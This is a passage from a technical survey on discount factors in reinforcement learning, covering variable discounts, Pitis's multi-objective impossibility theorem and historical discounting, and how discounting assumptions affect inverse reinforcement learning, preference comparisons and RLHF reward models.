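In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, the chance of ending is 4/9 after a step on the high path, 1/36 after a step on the middle path, and 0 otherwise. Staying on the high path forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.9 × 5/9) = 50, the required value. Changing the chance of ending can also remove discounting altogether. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace an existing chance of ending T with 1 − γ(1 − T) and set the discount factor to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the task already has a 0.1 chance of ending, the new chance is 0.19.

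This is harmless if the walk really might end, but otherwise the model gives false predictions, such as that the walk will probably have stopped an hour from now. To train a learning agent on this model, the designer has to cut off runs at random, because the real process doesn't end. Only about 0.3 per cent of runs would continue after ten steps on the high path, so the agent would learn little about what happens later.

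The invented ending also has a utility of 0, which makes it exactly as good as staying in the middle forever. But the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. If we subtract 50 from every utility and recompute the rewards, the ending becomes as good as staying high forever, although the preferences between real plans are the same. The designer therefore needs to check that the terminal state's utility is right before using it for a real event, such as someone switching the agent off.

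Raising γ is enough to convert multipliers between the old γ and 1. A multiplier above 1 cannot be converted if its action may return to its starting state, as the slipping walker's may. At γ = 0.9, a multiplier of 1.2 would need an ending probability of −1/3.

### Several objectives with different discounts

Agents often have to serve several people or pursue several aims, and there is no reason to expect all of them to have the same discount factor. In his 2023 paper, Pitis asks when a single set of preferences can combine them. He gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple. Each individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency. He requires the following of the combined preferences:

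- they also satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency;
- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, a condition called Pareto indifference;
- they exist for every possible combination of individual preferences;
- each individual's preferences can make a difference to them.

Pitis proves that no combined preferences meet all these conditions if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The theorem assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on history.

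The proof starts from Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If the individuals and the group satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group satisfies Pareto indifference, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy. Pareto indifference allows negative weights, which Pitis wants in case an individual is, for instance, a sociopath.

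Suppose the wife discounts by 0.5 per step, the husband discounts by 0.9, and both have a weight of 1. After some action, the robot can follow plan P or plan Q. P is worth 10 more than Q to her and 8 less to him, so the group prefers P by 2. Before the action, discounting shrinks these differences to 5 for her and 7.2 for him, so the group prefers Q by 2.2. This reversal violates dynamic consistency.

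Other weights don't solve the problem. Suppose the wife is indifferent between two plans and the husband prefers one by some amount D. Before the action, the group then prefers that plan by 0.9 × D times his weight. Dynamic consistency gives the group its own multiplier for this action, so the amount must also equal that multiplier times D times his weight, which makes the multiplier 0.9. The same argument with two plans that matter only to the wife makes it 0.5. These results conflict unless one spouse has a weight of zero, which the last condition rules out.

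The argument concerns a single action in a single state, so letting the discount vary by state and action doesn't help. The theorem therefore goes further than the cliff example, which a variable discount can represent exactly. If everyone has the same discount, the conflict disappears and an ordinary weighted sum of rewards is enough. Pitis also raises the possibility of an objectively correct discount that could apply to everyone regardless of their preferences, but he leaves that question open. Harsanyi's theorem similarly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

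### The Procrastinator's Peril

The agent from the discussion of dynamic consistency, which plans to play for one day but ends up playing forever, is a group of this kind. Its discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Pitis calls its situation the "Procrastinator's Peril". Its best plan, worth 3.20, is to play once and then work forever. But an MDP always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, and with one state, such a policy treats all days alike. No Markov reward on this single state can therefore make "play once, then work" better than every such policy.

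Pitis avoids the impossibility result by letting the weights depend on history. After each action, every objective's weight is multiplied by that objective's discount factor and divided by the group's. This is the same running product as before, now kept separately for each objective. If the group and work both have a factor of 0.9 and play has a lower one, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls.

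| Day | Weight on play | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow, so it takes the higher reward each day. It plays on the first day and works from then on, as planned. When the individual discount factors are constant, as they are here, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent only has to add a clock to its state. When the factors vary with the state or the action, it has to keep one number for each objective.

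The axioms don't determine the group's own discount factor. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, playing would always earn 0.50, while the reward for working would rise from 0.30 to 0.54 and then 0.97. The agent would still play once and then work, and the plan would still be worth 3.20. The factor matters only for comparing situations that follow different histories. Pitis mentions several ways to choose it, such as taking the highest individual factor or making the weights add up to 1 at every step. He warns that the choice is a normative question, which a designer shouldn't settle by picking whatever seems to work.

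### Who decides later on?

Economists have run into the same conflict in evaluating consumption over time. Pitis names work by Stéphane Zuber, by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, and by Martin Weitzman as the closest results to his own.

A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose the couple adds up its two discounted values again each day. For something both of them value equally, the group's weights at delays of zero, one, two and three days are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. The group's daily discount factor therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, and it approaches 0.9 at long delays.

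Suppose the couple can choose between a prize of 1 on one day and a prize of 1.25 on the next. The wife always prefers the earlier prize, because half of 1.25 is less than 1. The husband always prefers to wait. As a couple, they prefer to wait if the earlier prize is at least two days away, but otherwise take the earlier prize. So their joint discounting resembles hyperbolic discounting, although each of them has a constant discount factor.

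History-dependent weights prevent this change of mind by keeping to the comparison the group made at the start. As a result, the more patient member gradually comes to dominate the group's choices. After ten days, the wife's weight is 0.3 per cent of her husband's. She agreed to this on the first day in the sense that it follows from her own discounting, but on the eleventh day she cares about that day as much as she cared about the first day when it came.

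According to Pitis, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showed in 1978 that Koopmans's stationarity condition and some mild axioms make the first period's preferences decisive for all time. Giving every generation a positive weight barely helps. Pitis argues that if utilities are bounded and there are infinitely many generations, some finite number of early generations still decides everything.

The agent could instead maximise the average value over the states it visits in the long run, which gives no date special weight. In the Procrastinator's Peril, this objective selects working forever, worth 3.00. But playing on the first day would make the first decision-maker better off and harm nobody, since every later decision-maker could still work forever.

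Pitis proposes two compromises between early and late decision-makers. One is the limited commitment from the discussion of dynamic consistency. The agent achieves it by resetting the weights at fixed intervals, but it then plays again after every reset. Pitis prefers the other compromise, which he calls "historical discounting". It moves the weights gradually back towards current preferences:

new weight = η × (old weight × individual discount / group discount) + (1 − η) × current weight.

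With η = 1, the first day's preferences determine every choice. With η = 0, the agent chooses anew each day according to that day's preferences, and it procrastinates. If preferences stay the same and the group's discount factor is 0.9, any η above 0.9 and below 1 makes the agent play only on the first day.

In a numerical example, Pitis lets preferences change over the first ten steps, so that the agent comes to value one day of play in every ten. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps, and its behaviour is worth only 2.635 by the same standard. With η = 0.9, the later decision-makers thus get most of what they want while the first gives up little, but the agent no longer satisfies dynamic consistency exactly.

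### Keeping track of the total

A larger state can also help when someone's preferences concern the total reward, as with an agent that wants to come close to a target. The stock that Pires and colleagues add to the state is the record of past rewards relative to a target from the discussion of risk. If the stock is c and the agent receives a reward r, the new stock is

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

The initial stock is the negative of the target. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples, with a reward of 1 per apple and no discounting. The agent starts with a stock of −3 and tries to bring it to 0. If it started at −2, the same trained agent would collect two apples.

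The stock must be divided by γ because the target is for the total as valued from the start. With γ = 0.9, a stock of −3 becomes −3.33 if the agent waits one step. Each later apple then counts for only 0.9 times as much, so the agent needs more apples to make up the same shortfall.

Pires and colleagues then turn the goal into an ordinary reward. Let f(x) be the utility of ending up x above the target, and let α be the constant from their condition, indifference to γ. The reward for a step is

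αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0).

The sum of these rewards, discounted by α, is the utility of the final result minus the utility of the initial stock. Each reward is again a change in utility, but the agent needs to know only the stock rather than its full history. In the apple example, f(x) is minus the distance from the target, and α = 1. The first three apples earn 1 each and a fourth earns −1, so the agent stops at three.

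The stock and the running product sometimes contain the same information. For the agent whose utility for a total of G points is 1 − 2^(−G), the running product after G points is y = 2^(−G). With a constant discount of 1, a step that gives one point earns 0.5y, so the agent earns 0.5 for its first point, 0.25 for its second and 0.125 for its third. Recording the total instead gives the same rewards, because each equals the change in utility. In a task with a fixed end, either method replaces the variable discount with a constant one.

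If the points are discounted by a γ below 1, the agent no longer satisfies indifference to γ, and the stock alone is not enough. Other researchers have used a state that records both the discounted total so far and the value of γᵗ, which amounts to adding a clock. Pires and colleagues suspect that this removes the need for their condition but don't prove it.

The stock can even help with a goal that violates independence. For example, an investor may want to maximise the average return over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, a criterion called conditional value-at-risk. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one can do this by choosing a suitable starting stock and then maximising the expected value of the final stock, counting any surplus above zero as zero. From then on, the agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. The right starting stock depends on the starting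 state, so the designer has to search for it.

To test the approach, Pires and colleagues built a learning agent that receives the stock as an additional input. They report that a single trained agent could reach different specified scores in the Atari game Pong when they changed its initial stock.

But Pires and colleagues prove that no stock can turn a goal into a reward if the goal is not an expected utility of the discounted total. Under their example goal, a policy is acceptable only if its total is certain not to be negative, and all other policies are equally bad. In a task with a fixed end and no discounting, they can still find a best policy for this goal by calculating with whole probability distributions of totals instead of their averages.

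## What does this mean for learning rewards from people?

Many goals are too complicated for a designer to write down as rewards, so researchers infer rewards from what people do, or from which of two behaviours they prefer. Every such method needs a rule for combining rewards over time, usually a constant discount or a plain sum. If a person's preferences require a varying discount, a method that uses either rule will still produce a reward, but it may misrepresent those preferences.

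### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model of how someone with a given reward would act. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a and behaving optimally afterwards. Mistakes that lose a lot of value become rarer as β increases.

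The analyst usually fixes γ in advance, which assumes temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every step. The cliff walker violates this axiom.

An observer can't detect the violation from optimal behaviour. An optimizing MDP exists for every γ below 1, so Pitis concludes that inverse reinforcement learning always has a solution in theory. For any behaviour that satisfies his axioms, there is a reward that explains it. An analyst who watches the walker go straight down to the low path can explain this equally well using a γ of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, so a good fit isn't evidence that the analyst chose the right discount factor.

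Optimal behaviour also reveals little about how a person ranks other policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that two rewards can have the same optimal policies but order the rest differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Mistakes are more informative, because people make small mistakes more often than ones that lose a lot of reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst knows γ and the transitions, the behaviour determines the order of all policies.

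This guarantee depends on some constant γ being correct. Suppose the cliff walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1. In the middle, walking down at once is worth 80 and waiting one step first is worth 70, so the walker steps down about 73 per cent of the time. At the top, the values are 70 and 60, so the gap and the probability are the same. The multipliers for staying, 0.875 and 0.5, do not affect these frequencies, because Q* is the value of each choice when optimal behaviour follows it.

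An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 can fit this behaviour perfectly with the optimizing MDP. But that MDP wrongly ranks moving to the middle permanently above staying at the top permanently, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

### When the assumed discount is wrong

Now suppose a constant γ does describe the person, but the analyst assumes a slightly different one. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that in every environment where actions affect the transitions, any error in γ, however small, means the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. They consider two rewards that far apart to be almost unrelated.

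For example, suppose a person can go straight home, which earns 1, or enter a room and leave it at the next step, and they go straight home. One candidate reward gives 0 for entering and 0 for leaving, and another gives 910 for entering and −1,000 for leaving. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.91, entering and leaving is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0 under the second candidate too, so both candidates fit the person's choice equally well. But if the true γ is 0.90, entering and leaving is worth 910 − 900 = 10 under the second candidate, which is more than going home. An agent with this reward and the person's true discount factor would enter the room.

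Researchers call adding such offsetting rewards potential shaping. If we make these rewards large enough, any error in γ, however small, can produce the same result.

The theorem describes the worst case. In the example, an algorithm that favours small rewards would pick the first candidate and make no mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, but the analyst would then have to make sure the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

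The theorem also compares both rewards under a single discount factor, but designers don't always use them that way. If the analyst infers a reward with γ = 0.91 and then trains an agent with γ = 0.91 in the same environment, entering the room is again worth 0 and the agent goes home, because the two errors cancel. A wrong γ does harm when a designer uses the reward with a different discount factor, in a changed environment, or to compare policies that aren't optimal.

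Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the transitions. An error about β is harmless by comparison, because the inferred reward still orders all policies correctly. An analyst also can't look up the right γ, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

### People who change their minds

Many experiments suggest that no constant γ describes how people behave. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites psychological and economic studies since the early 1980s in which hyperbolic discounting fits the choices of people and other animals better than a constant γ does. A 2002 review by the economists Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue concluded that the standard model of discounted utility had little empirical support.

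These findings concern how people behave and do not test what rationality requires. Pitis points out that people regularly violate the axioms of rationality, so a model can fail to describe them and still be the right standard. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish a person's goals from the behaviour that emerges when they pursue those goals. But the gap between goals and behaviour is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to infer a person's goals from what they do.

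Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. A person can go home, which earns 0, or buy a membership, which earns −1. A member can then go home or exercise, which earns −16 at first and 30 one step later. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is the best plan. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

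The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this change of preference. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan. A "naïve" person makes the best plan at each step without foreseeing that they will abandon it. A "sophisticated" person foresees the change and plans around it.

| Person | Behaviour | What an analyst with a constant γ would infer, if going home earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys a membership and exercises | The benefits of exercise outweigh the costs |
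| Naïve | Buys a membership and goes home | Buying a membership costs the person nothing, or is even pleasant |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | The benefits of exercise don't outweigh the costs |

All three people have the same rewards. With these rewards and a constant γ of 0.9, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so an agent that discounted this way would exercise.

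Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if the analyst uses the correct hyperbolic model and has unlimited data. Suppose the analyst knows how the person discounts and which of the three types they are, but wants to find the best policy under a constant γ. If γ differs from the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the person but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds in every task that must end within a fixed number of steps, as long as actions can affect the chance of reaching some state before the end. If γ matches the person's discounting at the first step but not at later ones, the problem still arises in some tasks.

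The designer of a gym assistant therefore has to decide whether the assistant should serve the person's preferences from before the purchase or those from after it, which the person's behaviour can't determine. Separately, the designer has to work out what rewards the person has, and behaviour only partly determines those.

### Can choices reveal the discount factor?

Economists also infer preferences from choices made over time. Rawat describes the defining challenge of econometrics as identification, or determining whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces the problem to John Rust, who showed in 1994 that choices don't determine the discount factor without further restrictions. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choice probabilities alone can't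 separate the discount factor from current payoffs. Studies in this field typically treat the discount factor as known.

Suppose an owner is just willing to carry out a repair that will save 10 next year. The owner may have a γ of 0.9 and find the repair as bad as losing 9 now, or have a γ of 0.5 and find it as bad as losing 5 now. We can't tell which from the choice.

Economists often look for an "exclusion restriction", a factor that changes the future consequences of a choice but not its current payoff. Suppose the same repair saves some owners 20 next year instead of 10. If the extra 10 affects their choices as much as an immediate payment of 9 would, their γ is 0.9.

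Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this reasoning is less conclusive than economists had commonly thought. Each exclusion restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor, but the equation may have several solutions. For example, suppose the factor that differs between owners brings 10 next year and takes away 10 the year after, so it is worth 10γ − 10γ² today. If the owners' choices imply a value of 0.9, γ could be 0.9 or 0.1. There are always finitely many solutions, so a second source of variation may rule out the wrong ones.

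More flexible forms of discounting require more restrictions to identify. Economists often model a bias towards the present by giving rewards one, two and three steps away the weights βδ, βδ² and βδ³. Here β is an extra discount on all later rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that an analyst needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify β and δ.

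Another option is to assume something about the shape of the payoffs, for instance that an ageing machine never becomes cheaper to run. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* uses shape assumptions from economic theory to identify the discount factor.

Pitis proposes that inverse reinforcement learning should look for a reward and a variable discount together. It could then represent the cliff walker correctly, but identification would be harder. A variable discount has a separate unknown for each state-action pair, five of them in the cliff example, and we would expect to need at least one restriction for each. Fixing a single γ avoids this, but it assumes that the discount is constant. A clever algorithm probably couldn't avoid the trade-off, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that one can't learn both a reward and a behavioural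 model from a single set of behaviour just by preferring the simplest combination.

### Comparing short segments

Researchers can also show people two behaviours and ask which is better, instead of observing behaviour. Pitis notes that different studies have asked about single actions, whole policies, complete trajectories and parts of trajectories, and that preferences over any of these can violate asymmetry without further assumptions.

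In a common method, people compare two short segments of behaviour, and each segment's score is the sum of its rewards. If the sums are A and B, the method assumes that a person prefers the first segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(B − A)), and it looks for rewards that make the observed answers likely. Summing rewards without discounting assumes additivity, the axiom that sets every multiplier to 1. The method also assumes that people ignore what happens after a segment ends.

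The machine example shows why that matters, because running the machine earns more than servicing it but may break it. The table scores three one-step segments at γ = 0.9, where a working machine is worth 60 and a broken one is worth 0.

| Segment | Summed reward | Reward plus discounted value of the final state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Run, and the machine survives | 10 | 64 | 1.4 |
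| Run, and the machine breaks | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |

Summed reward ranks running the machine above servicing it even when the machine breaks, because the loss comes after the segment ends. Including the value of the final state corrects this, but running still ranks higher when the machine doesn't break.

The last column shows an alternative associated with W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors, in which people judge a segment by its regret. The regret of a step is the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Running once and then servicing is worth 58.6 in expectation, so the regret is 60 − 58.6 = 1.4 whether or not the machine breaks. Regret thus takes into account every outcome the decision could have had, whereas the middle column counts only the one that occurred. People could judge a segment either way, and this ambiguity led Pitis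 to reject trajectories as the object of preference. A regret model resolves the ambiguity by explicitly assuming that people judge by regret, which may be wrong for a particular person.

A regret model still requires choosing a discount. On the cliff, waiting for two steps loses 15 at the top and 18.75 in the middle, but any constant γ that matches the loss from the first step makes the two losses equal. Someone who judged these segments by their true losses would consider waiting in the middle worse, and a regret model with a constant γ couldn't account for that judgment.

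An algorithm can also learn misleading rewards if it assumes that people add up rewards when they actually judge by regret. On the cliff, it would learn a reward of 0 for every step down and −10 for every wait above the low path. Walking straight down is still the best policy under these rewards, but if a rockfall closes the descent from the middle path, the agent moves to the middle path and stays there. This is the same mistake as in the optimizing MDP. It happens because regret measures how bad an action is when the best alternatives remain available.

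### One reward for a whole response

Developers of language models often use comparisons too, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each response a single number. If we treat the response as one action, there are no later rewards to discount, so the response's value equals its reward for every γ. The method doesn't need additivity either, because it never adds rewards from different steps.

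The discount factor starts to matter if we treat each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate step. A reward at the end of a response with n tokens is then multiplied by γⁿ when valued from the start. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.05 for 300. A shorter response could therefore score higher than a longer one that people considered better. Setting γ = 1 preserves the comparison people made.

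The choice of discount factor matters again when a model works as an agent and takes many steps to complete a task. Suppose a careful approach takes 200 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a hasty one takes 50 steps and succeeds half the time. Success earns a reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 0.99 per step, the careful approach is worth 0.12 and the hasty one 0.30. With γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.74 and 0.48, so a change of less than 0.01 in the discount factor reverses their order.

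A developer can't work out which value of γ to use from a person's judgement of the finished work, unless the person also took the time into account. Even then, a constant γ discounts every step by the same factor. A user may not mind if the agent reads ten more files, but may mind a lot if it makes a customer wait for ten more replies.

### Boltzmann choice with a variable discount

The Boltzmann model is a common assumption in all of these methods, and the formula for comparing two segments is a special case of it. In 2026, Pitis asked which axioms lead to this model, and he showed that they don't have to include a constant discount. He starts from the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, applied to deterministic plans, which give each action a reward and its own multiplier γ(s, a). He then adds the following conditions on how an agent chooses between actions with values Q:

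- the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values;
- the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose without that option;
- a better action has a higher probability, and improving an option never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

The first two conditions are forms of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Given at least three actions and multipliers below 1, Pitis proves that an agent satisfies all the conditions if and only if some β > 0 exists such that it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)) and values a state at

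V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

The exponential form comes from comparing three actions. If a is better than b by 1 and b is better than c by 1, then the odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. So if a difference of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a difference of 2 must give odds of 9 to 1. Adding differences multiplies the odds, and exponentials are the only increasing functions with this property.

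The second condition determines the value of having a choice. Suppose β = 1 and three actions are each worth 10. Under the formula, the choice is worth 10 + ln 3, or about 11.10. Removing one action lowers this to 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69. The loss of about 0.41 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.41), or one third, as expected for one of three equally good actions.

With only two actions, the argument about odds doesn't work, and many other formulas satisfy the first condition. Pitis points out that this is the case when people compare two responses from a language model. The exponential formula may still be sensible there, but the axioms don't require it.

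The axioms determine the rewards and multipliers only for deterministic plans, so Pitis also has to assume that the same numbers apply when the agent will make further random choices.

Multipliers above 1 can cause problems for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. In one example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2. The best policy is to always choose the safe action, which gives a value of 20. A Boltzmann agent sometimes takes the risky action, and if β is below about 0.38, it does so often enough that the equation for V has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this example.

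The theorem shows that researchers learning rewards from people can keep the Boltzmann model and drop the constant discount. But Pitis offers his conditions as a standard for designing agents, not as a description of people, and he warns that they fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the distinct response 9 per cent. Pitis cites 2023 work by Wanqiao Xu and colleagues, who found that reward models trained under this kind of assumption can misrank responses when the candidates include many near-duplicates.

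We can also infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. If we double every reward and halve β, the agent makes the same choices. This ambiguity doesn't affect how policies are ranked, because the multipliers stay the same.

### Asking for the discount directly

Bowling and colleagues instead recover the reward and the discount from a person's preferences between lotteries. Their algorithm uses the empty history, every history with a single step t, and every history t·t that repeats the step. It sorts these histories from worst to best. It then finds each history's utility from the break-even odds between the best and the worst one, as in the example of the traveller to Cardiff, and shifts the scale so that the empty history has a utility of 0.

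The reward r(t) is then u(t). To find the discount, we can apply their formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) with t itself in place of h. This gives u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t), and therefore

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, provided that u(t) is not 0.

The table shows how this would work for a step along the high path of the cliff, which has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5. It includes only four histories for simplicity.

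| History | Utility | Break-even chance of the best history |
|---|---|---|
| Step down from the middle | −10 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0 | 21% |
| One step on the high path | 25 | 74% |
| Two steps on the high path | 37.5 | 100% |

Compared with nothing, two steps are worth 79 points and one step is worth 53, so γ is 79/53 − 1, or about 0.49. The small difference from 0.5 comes from rounding. But if the person had answered 72 or 76 per cent instead of 74, the estimate of γ would have been 0.55 or 0.44. Errors of this size matter more when γ is close to 1. On the low path, where each step earns 10, staying forever is worth 67 if γ is 0.85 and 200 if γ is 0.95.

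The formula also fails for a step like staying in the middle, which has a reward of 0. Doing it twice is worth 0 as well, whatever the multiplier. We can instead use any other history h with a nonzero utility:

γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h).

If h is stepping down from the middle, staying first and then stepping down is worth −8.75, which gives −8.75/−10 = 0.875. The more general formula also lets us choose an h that could really follow t. The original algorithm needs preferences over some histories that can't happen, such as stepping down from the top twice in a row, and Pitis objects to requiring preferences over impossible sequences.

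The number of questions a person must answer grows quickly with the size of the task. A task with 100 states and 4 actions has 801 histories to evaluate. Narrowing each break-even chance to about one percentage point takes seven questions, so the person would face about 5,600 questions, plus thousands of comparisons for the sorting. Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, but a person would still have to answer all these questions. In practice, the designer would have to ask about a few cases and generalise.

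Pitis is more cautious about his own framework. He concedes that his axioms fall well short of a foundation for learning from preferences, because preferences over prospects are so hard to elicit. He suggests that it may be easier to ask people about total long-run effects than about individual multipliers. On the cliff, for example, staying forever is worth two undiscounted steps of reward on the high path and ten on the low path.

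This concession is a serious problem for anyone who wants to recover a complete utility function, but checking whether a constant discount is adequate requires much less. A designer could ask the walker, once at the top and once in the middle, which gamble between going down at once and staying forever is as good as waiting one step before going down. The answers are the break-even chances from the cliff example, 1/2 and 7/8, and neither requires a comparison between starting states. If the two answers differ by more than the walker's likely error, no constant γ fits these states. Similar answers would be weaker evidence, because the multipliers could still differ for steps that the designer didn't ask about.
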